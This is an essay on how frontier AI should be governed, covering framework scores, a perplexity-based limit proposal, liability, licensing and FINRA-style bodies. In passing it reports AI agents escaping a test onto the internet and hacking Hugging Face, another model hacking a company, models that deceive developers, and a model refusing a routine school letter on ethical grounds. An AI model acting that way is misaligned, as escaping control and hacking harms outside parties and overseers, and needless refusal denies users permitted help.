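The scores were low. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion would have scored 54%.

The gap was widest in governance, where a framework that copied the best of the others would have scored 75%, while the median score was 20%. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail. These faults are easier to fix than most, because appointing an auditor doesn't require scientific advances. Finding dangers that nobody has thought of yet is harder, and no company scored above 10% on having a process for it.

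The evaluators read only the companies' frameworks, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't measure its safety work as a whole. A company that did more than it had written down would score too low, and one that ignored its own promises would score too high. The evaluators also checked only whether a framework described a process, not whether the process would work. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's scores apply to its May 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten.

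The evaluation concludes that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own learning than as commitments outsiders can hold it to. A learning tool should be easy to change when experience shows that a rule was a mistake, while a commitment should be specific enough that outsiders can predict what the company will do and see when it does something else.

The two purposes conflicted at Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of changes to the policy that it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The company said the delay had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. That was a reasonable change for a team learning how to test models, but to an outsider relying on the deadline, the company had missed it and then extended it.

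The distinction matters more now that laws refer to frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that California's S.B. 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The state can therefore enforce some of a developer's promises. Unfortunately, the law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a promise to "consider" a pause is hard to break.

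### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a standard for the whole industry in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. He proposed that developers then agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone might be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

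A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N).

A perfect predictor would score 0. A score of 0.69 means the model gives the right token a probability of about 50% on geometric average. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

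The proposal has advantages. Unlike most tests, perplexity remains informative even when models get nearly every answer right. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds, from scores that OpenAI published for 13 models, that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast since, by about 0.156 a year. A regulator would want to know about such an acceleration.

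Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and act as assistants. Perplexity measures a model before that stage.

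OpenAI's models support Kaplan's first objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same perplexity but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

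Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their score per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log-loss of 1,000, a model that splits it into 1,000 tokens scores 1.0, while one that splits it into 1,300 scores about 0.77. If companies had to stop when a model scored below 0.8, only the second company would have to stop. Dividing the total log-loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this particular problem.

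The test text is harder to agree on. OpenAI measured its models on a small sample of its own code, which competitors can't use. A public text could end up in the training data and make a model look better than it is. A company trying to stay under a limit could also leave similar text out of its training data to make its model look worse.

Perplexity could still serve as one warning sign among several, which is roughly what Pachocki proposed, but these problems rule it out as the only limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measures closer to the danger the company fears, such as how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their computing power. These would be more informative, but a company has more room to decide what counts as research "by AI" than what its model's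 perplexity is.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and suggested perplexity as the measure. Altman presented the proposal as a way to carry out the 2026 Accord, whose signatories agreed to establish safety standards. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

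## The case for leaving standards to the companies

Some influential people in American AI policy think that a company worried about the pace of AI should slow down without waiting for a law. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down together and asked the government for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could discuss how. David Sacks, the White House's AI "czar" until March and now chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down but ask for nothing in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told them to stop pretending that they needed an exemption "so you can form a cartel".

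### No law, or no law yet

Trump comes closest to thinking that no law will be needed. He presented the 2026 Accord as proof that the industry can govern itself (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Sacks said that the signatories were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) he said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

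But Sacks already relies on product liability law, and he would accept another kind of law. He told Bloomberg that standards for transparency and auditing were a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of AI companies, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He mainly objects to having a regulator approve models before release.

Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. He also wants Congress to pass a law limited to significant risks because, he argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), a government without a clear statute can still put pressure on companies. In June, when testing was officially voluntary, the government unexpectedly used export-control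 powers to restrict two Anthropic models. Londoño calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". This is arguably worse than an open licensing system, because companies cannot appeal against unpublished rules.

Mark Zuckerberg also wants some government policy, but not a fixed review before each release. His essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, proposes that companies give the government partly trained versions of their models, along with engineers to help it fix weaknesses in critical systems.

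Peter Wildeford, who writes on AI policy, sees voluntary commitments as a stage on the way to binding rules. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (February 2025), he presents much of the case for them and then explains why he expects them to fall short. So most of these people defend a limited role for law, and only some of their arguments would justify having no law at all.

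### Developers know their models best

A developer's staff follow a model through training, so they know which safeguards failed in early versions and which test results were unexpected. An outside official may get only a few weeks to examine a nearly finished model. It seems sensible to let the people with the most information set the standards.

The restriction on Anthropic's models is an example of what can go wrong when the government steps in. According to Londoño, Anthropic said it had tested the models with government officials, who had assured it that the models were safe. The government then banned foreign users from the models, based on verbal evidence of a way around the safeguards, which another company had reported. It published no expert evaluation. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone, and they were unavailable for weeks.

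The best reply is that if Meta can lend the government its engineers and unfinished models, the government can learn much of what Meta knows without leaving the decision to Meta. A company may also know about a danger and not act on it. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The two sides therefore disagree about whether officials with good access could judge a model roughly as well as its developer. Even if officials couldn't, developers would have a stronger claim to run the tests than to set the limits. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, warns that providers increasingly do both, writing the standards used to measure their own systems.

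### Models change faster than laws

A legislature may take years to pass a rule, and by then the models it was written for may be obsolete. In an opinion piece for the *Washington Examiner*, Londoño argues for "avoiding rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology" before people understand its benefits. He adds that if a government tightens its rules at every advance, it will probably impose still harsher ones when more powerful models arrive.

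Zuckerberg is more worried about losing a race. He writes that competitors copy innovations within months, that even a two-month lead is extremely valuable, and that slowing American releases "even by a month" could put the country's leadership at risk. Frazier (2026), in *Manifesto Destiny*, contrasts his proposal with letting the federal government screen frontier models for up to a month. If foreign developers faced no such delay, a full month of screening would halve a two-month lead.

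That is a real drawback, but the delay need not grow with each release. A developer can work on its next model while officials examine the current one, so each release arrives a month late. Zuckerberg accepts that a company with a longer lead might do better to spend more time on new risks, so his argument supports a flexible timetable more than it supports having no review.

How quickly a law becomes outdated also depends on how specific it is. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden in calls that discouraged people from voting. Wildeford recounts that the Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million under a 1991 law against unsolicited prerecorded calls. The law still applied because it prohibited a type of call, regardless of how the caller produced the voice. A law that prescribed a particular test for biological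 weapons knowledge would probably become outdated much sooner. People still disagree about how often a regulator would have to update such details and whether it could do so in time.

### Early rules can become expensive

Rules written before anyone understands a technology may block benefits much larger than the harms they prevent. Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act as a warning. It requires US agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects. Full assessments sometimes take more than four or five years, and lawsuits can delay projects further, so a law meant to protect the environment has delayed clean energy. A review that long would have kept GPT-4 off the market until after GPT-5.2 was released.

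Compliance costs can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. Suppose a law costs every company $20 million a year to comply with, whatever its size. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 20% for one with $100 million. Large companies may welcome such rules. Pielemeier and colleagues report that in 2023 Microsoft proposed a new regulator to license both powerful models and the data centres that train them. Londoño expects companies to capture a regulator of this kind, and politicians to use it against companies they dislike.

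Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small developers, as New York did by setting its threshold at $500 million in revenue. For a company of that size, the same $20 million would be 4% of revenue, a substantial amount but probably not enough to put it out of business. Companies can also exclude rivals through limits they agree among themselves, which is why Sacks talks of a cartel. This argument therefore counts against some forms of self-regulation too.

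California's law has been in force for less than a year, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) treats its effects as still depending on how the state implements it. Better evidence on costs would help, mainly on how much a company just large enough to be covered spends on compliance, and whether the burden grows over time as it did with environmental review.

### Customers, investors and courts already punish failure

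A company whose model causes harm may lose customers and investors, and it may lose in court. Sacks argues that product liability and market pressure already discipline developers, and he agrees with Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, that companies that release unsafe models could face civil or even criminal cases. When Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", he at least acknowledged that safety matters to a company's finances.

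Voluntary commitments can strengthen lawsuits. To decide whether a company was negligent, courts often look at what similar companies do. If most developers test their models for a known danger, a victim can cite that practice as evidence that a developer that skipped the test was careless. A promise that no law required may therefore eventually have legal force, as Wildeford explains. But if every company relaxes its practice, the comparison becomes less demanding, although courts can still find a whole industry careless.

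Lawsuits should work fairly well for ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice to an identifiable patient, but they work badly for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't pay more than it has, so it expects to pay at most $1 billion. Its shareholders would therefore lose money on a $3 billion safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would prevent $10 billion of expected damage.

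Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, gives the simplest reply to Khan's view. If enforcement after the event were enough, it would be hard to see why so many bodies set standards in advance for things like buildings and electrical products. Europe uses both approaches. From 9 December 2026, EU law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The AI Act will continue to apply alongside these liability rules.

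The argument from reputation depends on how much a company loses after a failure, and the past few months should provide some evidence. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) notes that Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. OpenAI, despite its own hacking incidents, was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It may not get those terms, but seeking them suggests that it did not expect investors to leave.

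### The state should not decide what is true

A government that can block a model can also pressure its developer over the model's output. Londoño thinks the risk of political retaliation is particularly high for AI because people use it to create expressive content. An agency could discourage an opinion without openly banning it, by asking for more tests until the developer worked out which answers it objected to. The federal purchasing rules on "woke AI" already show how a government can favour one side while asking for neutrality, and a power to block releases would affect every user.

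Zuckerberg's broader objection is that there is "no single objective answer" to what makes a good life, so AI should serve each person's own goals. He complains that a rival's model refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. In that case a company imposed its values on a user, so his argument supports limits on companies as well as on the state.

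Leaving standards to the companies works better for values than for facts. A pregnant woman who asks about Tylenol needs to know what the studies found, whether or not the model shares her values, and someone still has to decide how the model should weigh those studies. Competition between companies with different standards for factual answers gives her some protection, because she can compare what their models tell her. A single official standard could put the same mistake in all of them.

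Defenders of regulation can reply that a safety review needn't touch any of this. Officials can test whether a model helps people make a virus without asking what it says about schools or vaccines, and Londoño's own proposal for a law limited to significant risks depends on that distinction being possible. The Anthropic episode gives some reason to doubt that officials would respect it in practice. State control over disputed facts would be too much for the public to accept in exchange for better virus tests, but legislators can require the tests without it.

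Leaving the decision to companies still concentrates power. Zuckerberg acknowledges this and writes that nobody, including himself, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. Meta is therefore giving its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. This goes further than its 2025 framework, which left release decisions to a leadership team. But Zuckerberg controls Meta. Frazier, who is sympathetic to the essay, also recalls that Facebook once let users vote on some policies and then ended the scheme.

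### Try first, legislate later

Wildeford's main argument for voluntary commitments is that they let companies find out which rules work. Companies first write their own policies, then agree on broad goals with governments. Practices that prove workable spread through the industry, and legislators can make them binding if too few companies follow them or if they prove too weak. Wildeford points to aviation, where airlines' voluntary standards later became the basis of formal regulation. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) also finds a useful role for such schemes in aviation and nuclear power.

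This is the most persuasive of the arguments, partly because it only requires companies to try out standards and doesn't require anyone to trust them forever. It also fits what happened in the American states, where the bills that copied industry practice were the ones that passed.

Wildeford himself gives the main replies to this case. Companies can abandon a promise while legislators wait, as Google did in 2025 when it dropped its commitment not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Competition pushes even willing companies to cut corners. Societies can also learn from a failure only if enough people survive it. The collapse of the Austin Dam in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but a failure that killed a large part of humanity would leave few people to make such changes.

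Zuckerberg's approach to biological weapons is vulnerable to this last objection. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and he says he would adjust Meta's strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Waiting for examples is reasonable when harms are small and appear gradually, but it would be a bad way to handle an engineered pandemic, because the first example might already be catastrophic.

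The trial period also needs an end. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns that treating voluntary rules as permanent could produce a decade of commitments without enforceable accountability. According to Basu, the 2026 Accord mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. People who want to legislate later could make their position much more convincing by naming a date, or a level of capability, at which a practice should become law, because without one their position is hard to distinguish from Trump's.

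## The case for binding external rules

Supporters of binding law don't expect a trial period to be enough, because a company can understand a danger and still find it cheaper not to fix it. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (September 2026) that companies' own rules won't ensure decisions in the public interest. Alex Pascal, the executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told NPR that reducing the risks will take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Duball reports that Pascal blames that race for unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people".

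Anthropic also wants binding rules, including an agency that could keep a dangerous model off the market, although the rules would apply to Anthropic itself.

### Who pays for a missing safeguard

An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, use this idea in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026) to argue that the large technology companies chose to push risks and costs onto society while keeping the savings, and that many of the same companies are now doing so with AI.

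Suppose a safeguard costs a company $20 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, of which the company would bear $10 million, perhaps through lost customers. The company would be spending $20 million to save $10 million, so it skips the safeguard, and society ends up $80 million worse off. Even careful, well-informed managers could make this choice, since knowing their model better than any official does would only make them more certain that the safeguard loses the company money.

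OpenAI's accident in July shows how an AI company's decisions can harm others. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) recounts that OpenAI was testing AI agents internally with reduced safeguards when the agents escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators found that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI wanted the test results and decided how to contain the agents, while Hugging Face had no say in that decision but had to deal with the break-in.

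### How liability, a fine or a licence changes the sum

If a company bears *b* of the harm, expects a penalty of *f* for skipping a safeguard, and would pay *c* to install it, it installs the safeguard when

*b* + *f* > *c*.

Liability raises *b*, and a fine raises *f*. Under a licensing rule, a company that skips the safeguard can't release the model, so it loses the profit. The table applies each rule to the same safeguard, with amounts in millions of dollars.

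| Rule | Expected cost of skipping | Cost of installing | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | Skip |
| Liability for all the harm | 100 | 20 | Install |
| Certain fine of 1 | 11 | 20 | Skip |
| Fine of 60, with inspectors catching one violation in four | 25 | 20 | Install |
| Licence, for a release worth 50 in profit | 50 | 20 | Install |

With liability, officials don't need to know which safeguard is best, because the company has a reason to find out. A fine requires a regulator to name the safeguard, but it works before anyone gets hurt. The fine also has to be large. Even if it were certain to be imposed, the $1 million fine in the table, New York's maximum for a first violation, would leave the company $9 million better off breaking the rule.

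Licensing gives regulators the most power, so their mistakes do the most damage. If the release were worth only $15 million in profit, the company would drop the model rather than pay for the safeguard, even if customers valued the model at far more than its price. Wheeler wants binding standards and a dedicated regulator but opposed the licensing agency that Altman had called for. *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Wheeler, 2024) describes licensing as impractical and anti-competitive.

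A rule that covers every developer also protects the careful ones. A company that voluntarily installs the safeguard is $20 million behind any competitor that doesn't, and requiring all of them to install it removes that disadvantage. This is why Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* calls for uniform, enforceable standards.

### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

Even full liability gives a company little incentive to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. If the $100 million of expected harm is a 1 in 100,000 chance of $10 trillion in damage, a company worth $1 trillion expects to pay only $10 million, so it skips the safeguard. A fine for skipping the safeguard avoids this problem because it is due before any disaster and only has to be tens of millions of dollars.

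Courts also work imperfectly. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, notes that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies. OpenAI now faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply. Slabe proposes a new criminal offence for companies whose AI agents cause preventable harm. This could deter managers more than damages do, but prosecutors could still act only after the harm had occurred.

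Legislators can still use liability alongside regulation, as the EU does. The AI critic Gary Marcus wants companies to pay for the damage they cause, but he objects to people who use liability as an argument against regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) attributes that argument to the investor Joe Lonsdale, whose interview Sacks had shared.

### People at risk have no vote

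The economic argument would no longer hold if companies could pay for all the harm they caused, but the democratic argument still would. Suppose a developer accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model would help someone carry out a deadly attack, and set aside enough money to compensate every victim's family. The people at risk have no vote in the company, so they would still have had no say in how much risk to accept.

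Wheeler and Baer want "democratic institutions answerable to the public" to write the rules. Wong argues in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that democratic procedures make lawmakers hear from a wide range of people and answer to their constituents. These procedures are part of why laws take so long to pass, so some of the delay that critics complain about gives other people time to object.

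The people at risk also can't rely on a promise that the company that made it can rewrite. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the 2026 Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company is most likely to redefine a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which is when the public most needs it. Legislators can rewrite laws too, but only by a public vote, and courts hold companies to the old law until then.

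The democratic argument has limits, because an engineered virus would also kill people in other countries, who can't vote for Congress. Wong adds that governments may turn industry's rules into law without asking whether those rules put company goals first. This is a danger in the United States because the successful state bills followed industry practice so closely. A law is still better than a company policy in this respect, because the people it fails to protect can campaign to change it.

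### Anthropic's proposed agency

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

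"Self-assessment is not enough," the framework states. Each developer would regularly have to give an outside evaluator its most capable models and its unredacted risk report, and the evaluator would publish a review. An agency could then act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not qualified or sufficiently disinterested.
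- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on the use of models already on the market. Anthropic presents these powers as options and is less sure about them than about the duty to test and disclose.

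They are also milder than the aviation rules Amodei compares them to, under which the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft before they enter service, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The framework doesn't require the agency it describes to approve every release. Under one optional limit, the agency could block a model as too dangerous only if the developer or the evaluator had already found it so. A developer that picked a lenient evaluator would then face little risk of being blocked. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. If legislators adopt the limit, they should treat random assignment as essential.

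Power over releases would also have come too late to protect Hugging Face. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that this summer's attacks happened during research and testing, before the companies had released the models, and calls for legal safeguards for development itself. Anthropic's framework covers this only partly. Its risk reports would include models that a developer uses internally if they are substantially riskier than the ones it sells. But a developer would have to report a loss of control only if it caused death or injury, or if the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It isn't clear that an attack like the one in July would qualify.

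### Can officials do the job?

Sharma argues that government, even at its best, lacks the agility and expertise to solve the problem alone, and would rather license the engineers. Wheeler agrees that existing agencies are badly suited to the task. He said in a podcast by Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024), *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*, that they lack the culture, structure and staff, and that a more agile approach would probably need a new agency. He also concedes in *Governing the AI Transition* (2026) that lawmakers tend to define the future by what they already know. A statute can allow for this by setting the duties and leaving the details to the agency. Anthropic, for example, wants an annual review of which developers the law covers.

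A shortage of staff could still make a law ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to require that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. If companies submitted eight models and CAISI had time to test five, the other three would be released before CAISI had finished testing them.

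Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, also propose a deadline, but they require an independent audit first. Developers would need a licence based on that audit, and approval would follow automatically after a set time, as in American merger review. This answers much of the worry about delay, and even if an overworked agency let the deadline pass, an outsider would already have examined the model.

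Other critics fear a capable agency more than an incompetent one. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) opposes a regulator under White House control. But the White House has already controlled releases without such a regulator. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the executive order of June 2026 explicitly forbids mandatory licensing. Yet *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that within weeks of the order, OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT 5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

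A statute could restrict this kind of power by listing the grounds for blocking a model and letting companies appeal. Anthropic suggests both, and says legislators could also require the agency to go to court for any remedy. A new law would not by itself remove older powers, so Beier and MacCarthy want Congress to hold export controls to the same standards, because otherwise a president could use them to bypass the new agency.

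### Do large companies gain from regulation?

A large company may profit from a law that costs it money, because compliance costs burden small companies most. Suppose compliance costs an established developer $20 million a year but keeps out a newcomer that would have taken $50 million a year of its profit. The developer gains $30 million a year, and its customers lose a cheaper or better product. The developer can also help write the law's definitions, and it earns a reputation for responsibility by asking for rules.

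Pielemeier and colleagues cite Cohere, a smaller developer, among those pushing back against the leading companies' proposals. Marcus quotes Senator Josh Hawley, who complained that the heads of AI companies were warning of the end of the world and wanted an antitrust exemption "as a reward".

Anthropic's framework gives some grounds for the suspicion. Developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, which Anthropic already does, so the duty would cost it less than a rival starting from nothing. But other terms would hurt Anthropic, because complying with the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law, and fines would rise with its worldwide revenue. If an agency with the power to block models simply benefited large companies, Google and Meta should want one too, and neither does.

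The size thresholds would exempt most newcomers. But Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a developer too small for the law to cover could build one. Legislators would then have to choose between sparing small companies the costs of regulation and protecting the public from their models. A threshold based on what a model can do, which Anthropic raises as a possibility, would be better for safety but worse for small competitors.

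Large companies can write the rules even without binding law. Wong observes that the largest companies often lead self-regulation too, because they can afford the research and advocacy. A sensible response is to judge a company's proposal by its terms and change the bad ones. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) applies this approach to the standards body that AI executives proposed to world leaders in June. It calls the offer "obviously self-serving" but recommends accepting it, provided that governments and civil society take part and that someone enforces the standards.

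### Rules that stop at the border

Strict rules in one country may send developers to another. Wong calls this "regulator shopping" and warns that governments may loosen their rules to attract investment. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin argues that no single jurisdiction can limit which capabilities exist, because the knowledge is public and anyone can buy the computing power. Koonin therefore thinks regulating how people use AI is much more feasible than regulating its development.

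A law can reduce developers' incentive to move abroad by applying to anyone who offers a model to the public in the United States, as Beier and MacCarthy propose. A developer that moved its offices overseas would then escape the law only by giving up its American customers. This works less well for models that anyone can download, and hardly at all for a dangerous experiment in a foreign laboratory.

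Some leakage would not make a rule worthless. If the $20 million safeguard prevents $100 million of harm but a share *x* of that harm simply moves to unregulated models, the rule still pays for itself as long as

100(1 − *x*) > 20,

which means that up to 80% of the benefit could leak away. The calculation leaves out the jobs and influence that a country might lose, and for a catastrophe that any one careless developer could cause, the leakage might well be above 80%.

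For such dangers, national law needs the support of an international agreement. Brookings suggests financial regulation as a model, since countries that ignore international money-laundering standards risk being blacklisted, and national regulators enforce shared capital rules for banks. Anthropic has raised the idea of an arms-control-style treaty with China to slow AI self-improvement. Beier and MacCarthy expect international agreements to take years and want Congress to act first. Even without a treaty, American rules would bind most of the companies that met with G7 leaders in June, so waiting for one would leave a lot of avoidable risk in place.

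## The case for industry rules under public supervision

Developers know more about their models than officials do, but only a public authority can make every developer follow the same rules. Supervised self-regulation tries to combine these advantages by putting an industry body under a government agency. Americans who propose this for AI usually cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates stockbrokers.

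### How FINRA works

An American brokerage firm has to join FINRA before it can trade securities. More than 3,000 firms belong, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). That budget is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA.

FINRA writes rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and how firms treat customers. It has to put a major change out for public comment and get the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them.

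Suppose a FINRA examiner finds that a brokerage firm has been overcharging customers. FINRA can fine the firm and make it repay them. For worse conduct, it can suspend or permanently bar the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Because membership is compulsory, a careful broker doesn't lose business to one that ignores the rules. Congress also wrote the system into law, so competing firms can agree on standards of conduct without breaking antitrust law. AI companies lack that protection, and the law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies antitrust as the main legal limit on private governance.

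### Four plans for AI

Thomas proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026, while studying at Harvard Law School. Google published its own version in June, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published another in July. Thomas added much more detail that month in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). In September, reporters learned that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to create such a body themselves.

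| Plan | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What follows a breach | Who oversees the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Each developer at first, the body later | The developer certifies, and outside auditors review yearly | The body enforces its rules, but Google names no penalties | A federal department |
| Hassabis | The body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | No penalty at first; later, no US release without a pass | The federal government |
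| Thomas | The body, if the agency approves | The body's examiners | Extra tests or monitoring; fines or suspension for major violations | A new agency, then the courts |
| The three companies | The body | Outside testers and certified auditors | Not made public | Nobody in government |

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Pielemeier and colleagues expand the acronym as Federal AI Regulation Organization. FARO would begin with little more than the companies' existing promises. Each developer would publish a safety framework, and auditors would check once a year whether the developer was following it. FARO would adopt common standards later.

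In this first stage, the developer could correct faults before the auditors finished their report, which would go to FARO in confidence and never be made public. A framework that required one afternoon of testing would pass this audit as long as the company tested for an afternoon.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the body test models from the start, with developers voluntarily handing over each model up to 30 days before release. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones that developers couldn't train for. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them to reach the American market. Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide whether the tests met that standard, so the voluntary stage could last a long time.

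Thomas gives the most thought to what happens when a company disobeys or the industry body does too little. The government agency could give the body a deadline to propose a rule on a particular danger, and write one itself if the body's answer was inadequate. Examiners would look at how developers choose data, train models and use them internally, so they could have inspected the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

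None of the plans gives the people at risk much direct power. Thomas's plan comes closest, with public comment on rules and a majority of independent board members. All four plans concern safety standards, so they would leave companies free to decide what a model tells a pregnant woman about Tylenol. Even a body limited to safety has to decide which harms count, and Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, criticises Google for making that decision itself.

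### What became of the plans

The idea attracted unusually wide support in July. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman called Hassabis's proposal "thoughtful" and that even Sacks thought it better than direct government regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a FINRA-style regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) noted that it was unclear what tests the administration wanted or who would pay for them.

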